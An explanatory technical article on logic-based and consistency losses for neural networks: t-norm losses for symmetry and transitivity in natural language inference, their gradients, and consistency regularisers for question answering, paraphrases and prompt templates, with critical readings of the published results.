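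A rule usually has to hold for every example in a dataset, which makes it a long "and" statement with one term per example. The training loss is either the negative logarithm of that statement's truth value or 1 minus the truth value.

### Deriving the losses for sentence inference

Natural language inference suits these losses because its three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral) constrain one another. The two standard datasets are SNLI and MultiNLI. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) describes how annotators read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one definitely not true, and one that might be true. Each pair is therefore labeled in only one direction, and ordinary training gives the network no feedback on its answer when the sentences are swapped.

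Li and colleagues derive all their losses from the product t-norm with the residuum. Write e(P,H), c(P,H) and n(P,H) for the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral. A label is a rule whose antecedent is always true, "true → Y", so a = 1 and the truth value is min(1, y/1) = y, the probability of the correct label. Joining the labels of a whole dataset by "and" multiplies these probabilities, and the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

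L_ann = Σ −log y

This is the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary training is thus the special case in which no rule has an antecedent.

Symmetry requires that P contradicts H exactly when H contradicts P. That is two implications joined by "and". With c for c(P,H) and c′ for c(H,P), the truth value is

min(1, c′/c) × min(1, c/c′)

One factor is always 1, and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. The negative logarithm is therefore

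L_sym = |log c − log c′|

The transitivity constraint concerns three sentences and has four parts:

| P and H | H and Z | P and Z must be |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | entailment |
| entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
| neutral | entailment | not contradiction |
| neutral | contradiction | not entailment |

Three pairs with three possible labels each allow 27 combinations, of which these rules exclude six. For the second row, the antecedent has the truth value e(P,H) × c(H,Z), and the residuum divides c(P,Z) by it. The loss is

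max(0, log e(P,H) + log c(H,Z) − log c(P,Z))

Take the train to Berlin again. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to "on a train to Berlin" entailing "travelling to Berlin", and 0.8 to the latter contradicting "having lunch in Berlin". The antecedent is then worth 0.72. If the network gives only 0.1 to the train contradicting the lunch, the loss is ln 7.2 = 1.97. At 0.72 or above it would be zero. The other rows work the same way, with 1 − c(P,Z) for "not contradiction" and 1 − e(P,Z) for "not entailment", and the transitivity loss L_tran adds up all four. The total is

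L = L_ann + λ_sym × L_sym + λ_tran × L_tran

where the two λs are weights that the researcher chooses.

A year earlier, Minervini and Riedel had used a hinge loss, the amount by which the antecedent's probability exceeds the consequent's:

max(0, p(antecedent) − p(consequent))

If the antecedent has several parts, the loss uses the smallest of their probabilities, which is the Gödel "and". The hinge equals 1 minus the Łukasiewicz implication, so the loss mixes two t-norms.

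### Scoring the same predictions

The table compares the losses for a single implication, where a is the antecedent's probability and b is the consequent's. The product loss is the one with the residuum.

| a | b | Product loss | Hinge loss | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | ln 4.5 = 1.50 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 3.92 |

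All three losses penalise the albatross predictions in the first row. Their values differ in the second row because they rest on different interpretations of the probabilities. If A implies B, then B is true in every situation where A is, so B must be at least as probable as A. The product and hinge losses penalise only violations of that inequality, so they are zero when both probabilities are 0.5. The semantic loss treats the two statements as independent, which gives a probability of 0.25 that A is true and B is false, and a loss of −ln 0.75 = 0.29.

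Neither reading is right in every case. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a bird or a stone. A network should give both "it is a bird" and "it is an animal" a probability of 0.5, and only the semantic loss would push it away from that answer. But a network can bring the product and hinge losses to zero while all its predictions remain uncertain. With three labels, a zero loss doesn't guarantee consistent answers. If a network gives contradiction 0.4 and the other labels 0.3 each, and for the swapped pair gives contradiction 0.4 and neutral 0.6, the symmetry loss is zero, but the predicted labels are "contradiction" and "neutral".

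The third row shows how strongly the product loss depends on ratios. Both probabilities are low when a network gives A 0.1 and B 0.01, yet the loss is higher than for the albatross. The hinge loss is small in this case because it depends on the difference. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) discusses the same choice between ratios and differences for DL2, a logic designed for machine learning that scores "x ≤ y" as max(x − y, 0). By that measure, 21,000 ≤ 20,000 is a thousand times as bad as 21 ≤ 20, whereas a ratio would score the two the same.

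The gradients differ as well. For the logits, whenever a is larger than b, they are

product loss: 1 − a for the antecedent, −(1 − b) for the consequent

hinge loss: a(1 − a) for the antecedent, −b(1 − b) for the consequent

For the albatross, the product loss gives +0.10 and −0.80, compared with +0.26 and −0.51 for the semantic loss, so it puts far more of the correction on "can fly". The hinge loss corrects the most confident contradictions most slowly. In the last row of the table, where the network contradicts itself very confidently, the hinge loss gives only +0.01 and −0.01, while the product loss still gives −0.99 for the consequent.

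### Equivalent formulas with different scores

"A and A" means the same as "A", but the product t-norm scores it as a², where a is the probability of A. If a is 0.9, repeating A lowers the score to 0.81, while the semantic loss uses 0.9 in both cases. In a list of facts, the repetition does little harm because −log a² is twice −log a, which only doubles that fact's weight. In an antecedent, it can reduce the loss to zero. If A has probability 0.5 and B has probability 0.3, the product loss for "A implies B" is ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. For "A and A implies B", the antecedent scores 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so the loss is zero.

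The product loss also differs between a rule and its contrapositive, although the two are logically equivalent. "Can't fly implies is not a bird" has a residuum of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so its product loss is 2.08, compared with 1.50 for the original rule. The hinge loss is 0.70 for both.

Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) measured this problem in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*. They computed the average truth value, over all inputs between 0 and 1, of formulas that are true whatever their parts are, such as "P or not P". A faithful logic would score 1 on every formula. The product t-norm with the residuum scores 0.50 on "P if and only if (P and P)", because one direction is worth p²/p = p and the other is worth 1, so the whole formula is worth p, which averages one half. Gödel (in the "not A, or B" form) and Łukasiewicz both score 0.75 on the same formula. Over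 the whole set, Łukasiewicz scored best, reaching 1 on most formulas, and the product residuum came second.

### Gradients that vanish or push the wrong way

A logic that preserves truth well can still be useless for training. The Łukasiewicz "and" of n statements is zero, with a zero gradient, unless the statements' average probability exceeds (n − 1)/n. Van Krieken and colleagues show that only a fraction 1/n! of possible inputs gives a nonzero gradient, which is half of them for two statements and one in 3.6 million for ten. With a thousand labelled digits, the average would have to exceed 0.999, but an untrained network gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so it would never start to learn.

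The Gödel "and" has a gradient for only its lowest input. Over a dataset, each step would therefore correct a single example, which may be a real exception to the rule, such as a raven painted red. The product "and" gives every input a gradient, but a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. Taking the logarithm solves this by replacing the product with a sum.

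Van Krieken and colleagues study a further problem with implications in a companion paper, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020). Suppose a network classifies an object as a raven but not as black. Raising "black" or lowering "raven" would satisfy the rule "ravens are black". Most things are neither ravens nor black, so lowering "raven" is usually the right correction. The Gödel residuum never lowers "raven" because it has no gradient for the antecedent. The product residuum has a gradient of 1/a for the consequent, where a is the value of the antecedent. If "raven" is at 0.1 and "black" at 0, it raises "black" with a gradient of 10, even though the object is probably not a raven.

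To test this, van Krieken and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with labels for 1% of the images. The rules linked the digit predictions to a second output, which predicted whether two images show the same digit. One rule was "if both images are zeros, they show the same digit". They used the withheld labels to check how often a correction to the consequent was right, meaning that the consequent was true.

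| Implication | Test accuracy | Share of gradient on the consequent | Of that, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 95.0% | – | – |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% | 50% | 3% |
| Product, "not A, or B" | 96.9% | 8% | 85% |
| Gödel, "not A, or B" | 96.1% | 10% | 88% |
| Product, residuum | 94.0% | 86% | 1% |
| Gödel, residuum | 90.6% | 100% | 7% |

Both implications that act mainly on the consequent did worse than using no rules. Wherever an implication corrected the antecedent, at least 97% of those corrections were right. The share of correct updates doesn't fully determine accuracy, though. Half of the Łukasiewicz implication's gradient goes to consequents, where its updates are nearly always wrong, yet it still reaches 97.0% accuracy. A smoothed version of the product's "not A, or B" form, which van Krieken and colleagues designed to weaken the gradient where the network is already confident,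 reached 97.3%.

Medina Grespan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the product residuum. They trained one network to classify digits from 1,000 labelled images, and two others to predict the last digit of the sum and of the product of the digits in two images. These two networks had no labels, only 5,000 image pairs and the rule that their answers must agree with the digit classifier's. They averaged 88.0% accuracy with the residuum, compared with 76.9% with the product's "not A, or B" form. The residuum also did best on text chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases, but the rules added little there. With a tenth of the training data, the rules raised F1 from 79.5 to 80.1.

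The two studies probably disagree because they used different rules. In the study by Medina Grespan and colleagues, the antecedent came from a classifier trained on labels and the consequent from a network trained without them, so a loss that mostly changes the consequent corrected the less reliable prediction. In the study by van Krieken and colleagues, two random images are both zeros in only about one pair in a hundred, so the residuum kept raising consequents for pairs to which the rule didn't apply. If so, no t-norm is best in general, and the choice depends on which side of the rule the network already predicts well.

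The comparison by Medina Grespan and colleagues also has limits. They could not train with Łukasiewicz logic until they replaced its "and" with a plain sum, and training with Gödel logic was unstable unless they first trained with the product. A logic loss was also unnecessary for the arithmetic task. When they trained the digit classifier first, used its predictions to label the image pairs, and trained the other two networks on those labels, the rules held for 89.9% of test pairs, against 89.1% with the joint loss. This method works only for rules whose antecedent determines the answer.

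### Training on the sentences that break the rules most

Minervini and Riedel wrote five rules for sentence inference:

1. Every sentence entails itself.
2. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A.
3. If A entails B, then B does not contradict A.
4. If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A.
5. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

Rules 3 and 4 together form the contrapositive of rule 2, because a pair that is not a contradiction must be an entailment or neutral. Listing them separately makes sense for a loss that compares the probabilities of single labels.

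They tested three pre-BERT networks, cBiLSTM, DAM and ESIM, on the SNLI training pairs. When ESIM, the most accurate, predicted that a premise contradicted a hypothesis, it failed to predict that the hypothesis contradicted the premise in 9.8% of cases. The rate was 16.7% for DAM and 46.2% for cBiLSTM. For 24% of sentences, cBiLSTM also failed to predict that the sentence entails itself.

Most sentences break no rule, so the network would learn little from a random sample. Minervini and Riedel therefore searched for sentences with the highest hinge loss. The search starts from a sentence in the training set or one sampled from a language model. It then changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence, and keeps edits that raise the loss. A language model filters out edits that produce improbable text. In one case, the first sentence was about a boy drinking from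 a fountain, and the second and third were both about "a male" getting some water. Replacing "male" with "man" in the third raised the loss for rule 5 from 0.00 to 0.94, because DAM predicted that the second sentence entailed the third but not that the first did.

For each batch of labelled examples, this search finds new offending sentences for the current network, and a gradient step then lowers the cross-entropy on the labels plus λ times the hinge loss on those sentences. The networks had already been trained, and this procedure ran for ten more passes over the data.

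Minervini and Riedel also built adversarial test sets, which are chosen to make a model fail. They took the SNLI test pairs with the highest hinge loss for a given network, added each pair in reverse order, and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. The table gives accuracy before and after the extra training on the sets built from 100 pairs.

| Network | Ordinary SNLI test | Set built against the same network | Set built against another network |
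|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 81.0% → 81.1% | 51.5% → 92.5% | 56.3% → 85.4% (DAM's set) |
| DAM | 86.3% → 86.4% | 47.4% → 83.3% | 55.7% → 71.4% (ESIM's set) |
| ESIM | 87.3% → 87.6% | 52.1% → 78.1% | 72.4% → 89.1% (DAM's set) |

The middle column overstates the gains. A network that breaks symmetry on a pair gets at least one of its two answers wrong, so before any extra training it scores at most about 50% on a set of its own worst violations. Almost any change to the network would raise that score. ESIM, for instance, gets 72.4% on DAM's set without any extra training. The last column is better evidence because nobody chose those pairs for the network under test. The gains there are still 16 to 29 points.

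The training made little difference on ordinary test sets. Five of the six results on SNLI and MultiNLI improved by less than 0.6 points, and only cBiLSTM on MultiNLI gained more, from 64.0% to 66.7%. Minervini and Riedel suggest that networks can score well on these datasets by exploiting quirks in how annotators wrote the hypotheses. If so, following the relations between labels more closely would have little effect on the score.

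### Symmetry and transitivity losses for BERT

Li and colleagues used ready-made sentences instead of a search. They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, and it was more accurate than the earlier networks but still inconsistent. When BERT predicted a contradiction for a pair in at least one direction, it gave a different label in the other direction about 60% of the time, compared with 54% for an older LSTM network trained on the same labels.

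The 60% is not directly comparable with ESIM's 9.8%. Minervini and Riedel started only from contradictions between premise and hypothesis, whereas Li and colleagues counted a contradiction in either direction. One of BERT's training runs gives about 43% when counted Minervini and Riedel's way. The test sentences also differ, because Li and colleagues used random pairs of image captions on the same topic. It is often unclear whether two randomly paired captions contradict each other or describe different scenes, so a network's predictions may be less consistent on them than on pairs that an annotator wrote to fit a label.

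Three sets of unlabelled data provided the examples for the consistency losses:

- **Mirrored examples:** every labelled pair with premise and hypothesis swapped and no label, for the symmetry loss.
- **Unlabelled pairs:** 100,000 pairs of captions from the image collection MS COCO, in both orders, also for the symmetry loss.
- **Unlabelled triples:** 100,000 groups of three captions, for the transitivity loss.

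They measured violations on 100,000 other triples and on pairs drawn from those triples. They fine-tuned BERT a second time with the new losses, so the fair baseline is a BERT fine-tuned twice on labels alone. The table gives global (ρ) and conditional (τ) violation rates for models trained on all the labels, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Symmetry ρ | Symmetry τ | Transitivity ρ | Transitivity τ | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy |
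|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, twice | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 84.0% |
| + mirrored examples | 6.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| + unlabelled pairs | 1.4% | 26.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| + unlabelled triples | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 90.2% | 84.2% |

Li and colleagues write that their losses can "almost annihilate" the inconsistencies. This is a fair description of the global rates, which fell by about nine tenths. But the conditional symmetry rate fell by only slightly more than half, and BERT's predictions were still inconsistent on a quarter of the pairs where it predicted a contradiction. The global rate fell further because the trained network predicted "neutral" much more often, which a later section examines. Transitivity also improved before the network was trained on any triples, and another section discusses how far such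 gains extend to constraints not used in training.

Labels alone did little to make BERT's predictions consistent. A BERT trained on 1% of the labels and all three unlabelled sets had a conditional symmetry rate of 34.0%, far below the 59.7% of a BERT trained on every label without a consistency loss. The first model's SNLI accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 80.3% for a BERT fine-tuned twice on the same 1% of labels.

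The stable accuracy partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the weights (λs) on the consistency losses. They picked them by accuracy on held-out labelled examples and discarded larger values, which made accuracy significantly worse, especially on SNLI. With all labels in use, the weight was 1 for the mirrored examples, 0.1 for the unlabelled pairs and only 0.001 for the triples. The experiment therefore shows only that some settings reduce violations without lowering accuracy.

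The triples also gave a weaker training signal. In the first pass over the data, the symmetry loss was above zero for about 98% of pairs, because two probabilities are almost never exactly equal. The transitivity loss was above zero for only 7% of triples, since its antecedents seldom hold. The formula is also a weak constraint. If fair coin flips decided whether A, B and C were true, "A and B imply C" would hold in seven of eight cases, so by the measure in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* it carries 0.193 bits, less than half as much as "A implies B".

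### Later work on the losses and the rules

The usual remedy for vanishing products takes the logarithm only at the outermost "for all", so it fails when a "for all" sits inside another connective, as in "all of these are birds, or all of those are fish". *logLTN* (2023) instead computes every connective on logarithms, aiming to handle any formula without numerical trouble. No single logic has prevailed, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) still treats Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product, DL2 and several other logics side by side. DL2 adds penalties for "and" and multiplies them for "or". Its penalty also depends on how a formula is written, since "A and A" gets twice the penalty of "A".

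Other studies have used the rules to test large language models, not to train them. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models judged pairs of mathematical sentences, and 49 of the 495 pairs judged contradictory were judged differently when the sentences were swapped. The human annotators of SICK, an older inference dataset, were less consistent. Human labels can therefore break the symmetry rule, and on such data the symmetry loss would conflict with the cross-entropy loss.

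A violation of transitivity can also have more than one cause. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) splits a hypothesis into its smallest claims, has a model such as GPT-4o judge whether the hypothesis entails each claim, and then has it judge each claim against the premise. Some of the resulting contradictions came from the first judgement, where the model misinterpreted a stilted claim such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich", a construction that is very rare in SNLI. A transitivity loss cannot identify which of the three judgements in the rule is wrong, and its gradient changes all of them.

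## Penalising disagreement between related questions and between paraphrases

The symmetry loss for sentence inference compares a network's prediction for two sentences with its prediction for the same sentences in reverse order. The same idea applies to any task where a researcher can build a second input whose correct answer follows from the answer to the first. If a question asks which of two rivers is longer, the answer to which is shorter must be the other river, and the answer to a paraphrase must be the same river. Training adds a consistency regulariser, a term that grows with the distance between the two predictions.

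*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general formula for such methods:

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is the input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of it, f is the output or hidden state that the method compares, d is a distance, and E is an average over the training data. The formula does not use the correct answer. For paraphrases, f can be the network's probabilities for the possible answers. For opposite questions, the answers to one question must be swapped first, so that the loss compares the network's probability that the first river is longer with its probability that the second river is shorter.

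### Building opposite and chained questions

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, applied this idea to RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. They used three datasets in which each question comes with a short text or description. WIQA questions are about how one event affects another, and the answer is "more", "less" or "no effect". QuaRel questions are about everyday physics and have two answer choices. HotpotQA includes questions that compare two entities, and the model has to find the answer in the text.

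| Dataset | Original question (answer) | New question (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRel | On which planet would the sun appear larger? (Mercury) | On which planet would the sun appear smaller? (Earth) |
| HotpotQA | Which magazine does Time Inc. own? (Golf Magazine) | Which magazine does Time Inc. not own? (El Nuevo Cojo) |
| WIQA | If a tsunami happens, will wood be more moist? (more) If wood is more moist, does more weathering occur? (more) | If a tsunami happens, does more weathering occur? (more) |

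A program makes an opposite question by replacing a word with its antonym, or by adding or removing a negation such as "not". Annotators went through the most frequent verbs and adjectives in the WIQA and QuaRel training questions and wrote 64 antonym pairs, such as "increase" and "decrease". The program rewrites every question that contains one of these words or fits a template such as "which is …".

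The program also works out the new answer, which in QuaRel and HotpotQA is the other candidate. In WIQA, reversing only the cause or only the effect in a question swaps "more" and "less", while reversing both leaves the answer unchanged. An answer of "no effect" never changes.

To make a chained question, the program looks for two WIQA questions where the effect in the first is the cause in the second. If the answer to the first is "more", the program combines the first cause and the second effect into a new question and gives it the second question's answer.

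Adding every new question might have changed the mix of training data too much, so Asai and Hajishirzi added a random sample. It contained 24,715 questions for WIQA, 836 for QuaRel and 3,538 for HotpotQA. The HotpotQA sample is about 4% the size of the original training set of 90,000.

### The two losses, and one pair in numbers

Write p(a | q) for the probability that the network gives to the correct answer a to question q, and mark the opposite question and its answer with a prime. The two losses are

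L_sym = | log p(a | q) − log p(a′ | q′) |

L_trans = | log p(a₁ | q₁) + log p(a₂ | q₂) − log p(a₃ | q₃) |

where question 3 is the chained one. Both losses follow the product t-norm of Li and colleagues. Unlike their transitivity loss, L_trans also penalises a conclusion that is more probable than the premises together. With probabilities of 0.9 for each premise and 0.95 for the conclusion, the premises are worth 0.81, the loss is 0.16, and gradient descent lowers the probability of a correct conclusion. The harm was probably small, since Asai and Hajishirzi gave this loss a weight of only 0.05. The weights on the symmetric loss were between 0.1 and 0.5.

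Asai and Hajishirzi kept both weights at zero for the first several passes over the data (three for HotpotQA), training only on the ordinary loss. An untrained network's answers are close to guesses, and making two guesses agree teaches it little.

One of Asai and Hajishirzi's examples concerns a text about hearing. The first question is whether a person with better-protected ears will detect less sound, and the correct answer is "more", meaning that the effect becomes stronger. In the opposite question the ears are less protected, so the correct answer is "less". The table gives the probability of the correct answer to each question after three kinds of training. Asai and Hajishirzi list only the probability of the answer that the network chose, so where it chose wrongly, the probability of the correct answer is at most one minus the listed value.

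| Training | "More" to the first question | "Less" to the opposite question | L_sym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.79 | at most 0.13 | at least 1.80 |
| With new questions | 0.93 | at most 0.28 | at least 1.20 |
| With new questions and penalty | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The penalty appears to have a large effect in this example, which the two researchers chose as an illustration. Its effect is less clear in a second example, a chain about squirrels in the snow. After training with the new questions, the network gave the three correct answers probabilities of 0.48, 0.94 and 0.43. The probabilities of the two premises multiply to 0.45, so L_trans is only 0.05, although the network was unsure of two answers. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.94, 0.93 and 0.87. The transitivity loss on this chain was already close to zero and could hardly have produced such a rise, so the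 rise must have come from what the network learned on other questions.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from L_sym in this setting. The new questions have labels too, so the ordinary loss already contains the cross-entropies C = −log p(a | q) and C′ = −log p(a′ | q′). L_sym is exactly the gap between them. For a weight λ,

C + C′ + λ |C − C′| = (1 + λ) × (the larger of the two) + (1 − λ) × (the smaller)

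With λ = 0.5, the question that the network answers worse counts three times as much as the other. In the hearing example, C is 0.24 and C′ is at least 2.04, so nearly all of the training update goes toward the opposite question. But as long as λ is below 1, gradient descent still raises the probability of both correct answers, as it would without the penalty. When both questions have labels, L_sym reweights them without adding a new target.

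### Separating the added data from the penalty

The table gives development-set results for networks trained with and without each component. The violation rate is the share of examples that break the symmetry or transitivity rule. The added questions in the second row were made by replacing words with related words from a dictionary, without using any logical rule.

| Training | WIQA accuracy / violations | QuaRel accuracy / violations | HotpotQA F1 / violations |
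|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 74.9% / 12.0% | 81.1% / 19.2% | 75.5 / 65.2% |
| + reworded questions | 75.2% / 12.3% | 83.3% / 14.5% | – |
| + penalty only | 75.8% / 11.4% | – | – |
| + opposite and chained questions | 76.3% / 6.0% | 84.5% / 13.3% | 78.0 / 6.3% |
| + opposite and chained questions, penalty | 77.0% / 5.8% | 85.1% / 10.3% | 76.9 / 7.2% |

On HotpotQA, the added questions removed nine tenths of the violations. The original training data contained no opposite pairs, and the network often gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. A few thousand added examples largely corrected this, and adding the penalty made both scores slightly worse. The paper's abstract reports 58% fewer violations, which matches the 58-point drop in the run with the penalty. The added questions alone reduced violations by 59 points. The 2.5-point F1 gain the paper also reports comes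 from the run without the penalty.

On WIQA, the added questions halved the violations, and the penalty then lowered them by another 0.2 points. The penalty alone reduced them only from 12.0% to 11.4%. With a fifth of the training data, the added questions again brought most of the benefit, raising accuracy from 61.1% to 72.1%. Including the penalty as well raised it to 73.9%.

The penalty clearly lowered the violation rate only on QuaRel, by three points, and higher accuracy can explain part of any such fall. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) calculate how much consistency a given accuracy A implies. If every problem is equally likely to go wrong under some phrasing, two phrasings are both right or both wrong with probability 1 − 2A(1 − A). On QuaRel, a pair of opposite questions breaks the symmetry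 rule when exactly one answer is right. If opposite questions are as hard as the originals, the three QuaRel accuracies of 81.1%, 84.5% and 85.1% imply violation rates of 31%, 26% and 25%. The observed rates fell by more, from 19.2% to 13.3% and 10.3%, so the network became more consistent than its accuracy alone would explain. However, chance could account for some of the three points, because QuaRel has only about 2,000 training questions and Asai and Hajishirzi don't report how much results vary between training runs.

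They also write that simple rewording brought no notable improvement. That is true of WIQA, but on QuaRel rewording lowered violations by 4.7 points, and questions built from logical rules lowered them by 5.9. Much of the gain on this small dataset may come from more training data of any kind.

The test of the penalty alone on WIQA was not entirely fair, because the penalty needs pairs and, without the new questions, could use only those already in the training data (3,238 opposite and 4,287 chained examples). For another 50,732 opposite pairs, a question was missing. A better test would add the new questions without their labels, so that the network could learn from them only through the penalty. Li and colleagues came close to such a test with unlabelled mirrored examples, which more than halved the conditional symmetry rate. A penalty can therefore change a network's answers considerably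 when the second input has no label. If a program can work out the label, training on that label seems to produce most of the improvement.

### A loss for paraphrases of the same fact

Paraphrases of a question should get the same answer, so no rule is needed to convert one answer into another. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, compiled ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a series and the network that first broadcast it. BERT fills the blank in "*Homeland* premiered on …" and in "*Homeland* originally aired on …", choosing from a fixed list of candidates for that relation. Consistency is the share of pattern pairs for which BERT gives the same answer. A program that always names the most common candidate is 100% consistent but about 23% accurate.

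Ideally the loss would penalise different answers directly. But the chosen answer is the most probable candidate, which changes abruptly when one candidate overtakes another, and gradient descent needs a smooth function. Elazar and colleagues therefore compare the full distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(Q ‖ R) = Σ Q(v) × log( Q(v) / R(v) ) (over every candidate v)

This is zero when Q and R are identical. It usually has a different value when Q and R trade places, so they add both directions:

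L_c = Σ [ D(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + D(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ) ] (over every pair of patterns n and m)

Later work often uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences from Q and from R to their average. The table compares these distances with Asai and Hajishirzi's loss, using invented probabilities for the candidates Showtime (the correct answer), NBC and ABC.

| "Premiered on" | "Originally aired on" | Log difference for Showtime | Two-way KL | JS |
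|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 4.58 | 8.89 | 0.63 |

The two-way KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few confident contradictions can dominate the loss. The JS divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The log difference requires knowing that Showtime is the right answer, but the two divergences don't.

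Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller version of BERT on three relations: a work's original language, what something is named after, and a series' original network. They added the consistency loss to BERT's usual loss for filling in missing words, on the same sentences. After three passes over the data, they tested BERT on 25 relations that they had not used for training or model selection. The table's last column counts a fact only if BERT is right on every pattern.

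| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Same sentences, no consistency loss | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| With consistency loss | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| With consistency loss over the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |

BERT can't have memorised these answers during the extra training, since the test relations were new. Training on the sentences without the consistency loss raised consistency by 2.7 points, and adding the loss raised it by another 3.1, a larger share of the total gain than on WIQA or HotpotQA. The consistency loss worked better when it compared only the candidates, which also leaves most of BERT's vocabulary unconstrained. Without the ordinary loss, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, for reasons explained in the section on shortcuts.

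Elazar and colleagues also tested the more consistent BERT on a practical task, answering questions about short texts. After fine-tuning on the SQuAD dataset, it did no better than the original BERT on either the original or paraphrased questions.

Other changes to a model have raised consistency by more. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) removed ambiguous duplicates from ParaRel and tested several models without any consistency training. BERT was again 58% consistent. The language model LLaMA reached 67% with 7 billion parameters and 71% with 65 billion. Atlas, which looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, reached 74% with only 330 million parameters, but 60% without them. These figures cover 30 relations instead of 25, so they are only roughly comparable with the 64.0% that the consistency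 loss achieved. Srikanth and colleagues, using two datasets of everyday reasoning, found that pretraining greatly increases consistency across paraphrases, while ordinary fine-tuning does not.

### Medical images, retrieved documents and reworded questions

A model that reads medical images should give the same answer to "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?", since both ask about fluid around the lungs. For the same chest X-ray, MedGemma-4B, a medical model that takes images and text, answered the first with a confident "yes" and the second with a hesitant "no". Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used LoRA to train the model on 500 pairs of paraphrased questions. LoRA keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices, here about 0.1% of the model's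 size. The loss is the cross-entropy on both phrasings plus half the two-way KL divergence between their "yes"/"no" distributions.

They tested the model on 158 other questions and counted how many answers changed when the question was reworded. The number fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%). Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions, which could easily be due to chance. On PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection not used in training, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

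They also measured how far the model's preference for "yes" over "no" shifted between phrasings. The average shift fell by 80%, from 1.63 to 0.33 on a logarithmic scale. A model that was less confident throughout would also show smaller shifts, so the drop in changed answers is better evidence of consistency. On separate validation questions, training the first eleven layers reduced the shift more than training middle or late layers.

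Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the trained model with the original. They also found that the KL term alone made the model answer "yes" to everything. These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement cross-entropy on both phrasings would have achieved without the KL term.

Training can also reward similar answers instead of penalising the distance between them. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a model reads retrieved documents and answers several paraphrases of a query. It receives one reward when its answers resemble one another and another when they are correct. Both consistency and accuracy improved, but training again combined the two rewards.

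*RoParQ* (2025) instead describes supervised fine-tuning on paraphrased questions, with reasoning in the training examples. It measures consistency by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across phrasings. This measure can miss contradictions, because a model that answered a different 80% of questions correctly under each phrasing would have a standard deviation of zero.

### Later tests of the penalty against extra phrasings

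Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran the comparison that the medical study lacks. They trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets covering other kinds of task. Each dataset has several templates, or different wordings of the same question. They compared training on one template per dataset, training on all templates in various orders, and adding a JS penalty called PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning).

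*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) gives the calculation for a version of PPCL that treats all templates equally. For each template, this version averages the model's next-token probabilities over every position in the correct answer to get a single distribution. It then averages the JS divergence over all pairs of templates. Averaging over positions discards word order, so two distributions could match even if the model predicted the same words in a different sequence. Cross-entropy also trains the model on the correct answer under each template, so every phrasing has a label, as in the work of Asai and Hajishirzi.

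Extra templates helped the smaller models considerably. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored answers by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With one template per dataset, Llama3.2-1B scored 0.210 on its worst template, averaged over the test datasets. Training on all templates, with one template per batch (the group of examples used for a single gradient step), raised this to 0.363. Training for five passes over the single-template data raised it only to 0.242, so the benefit did not come just from longer training.

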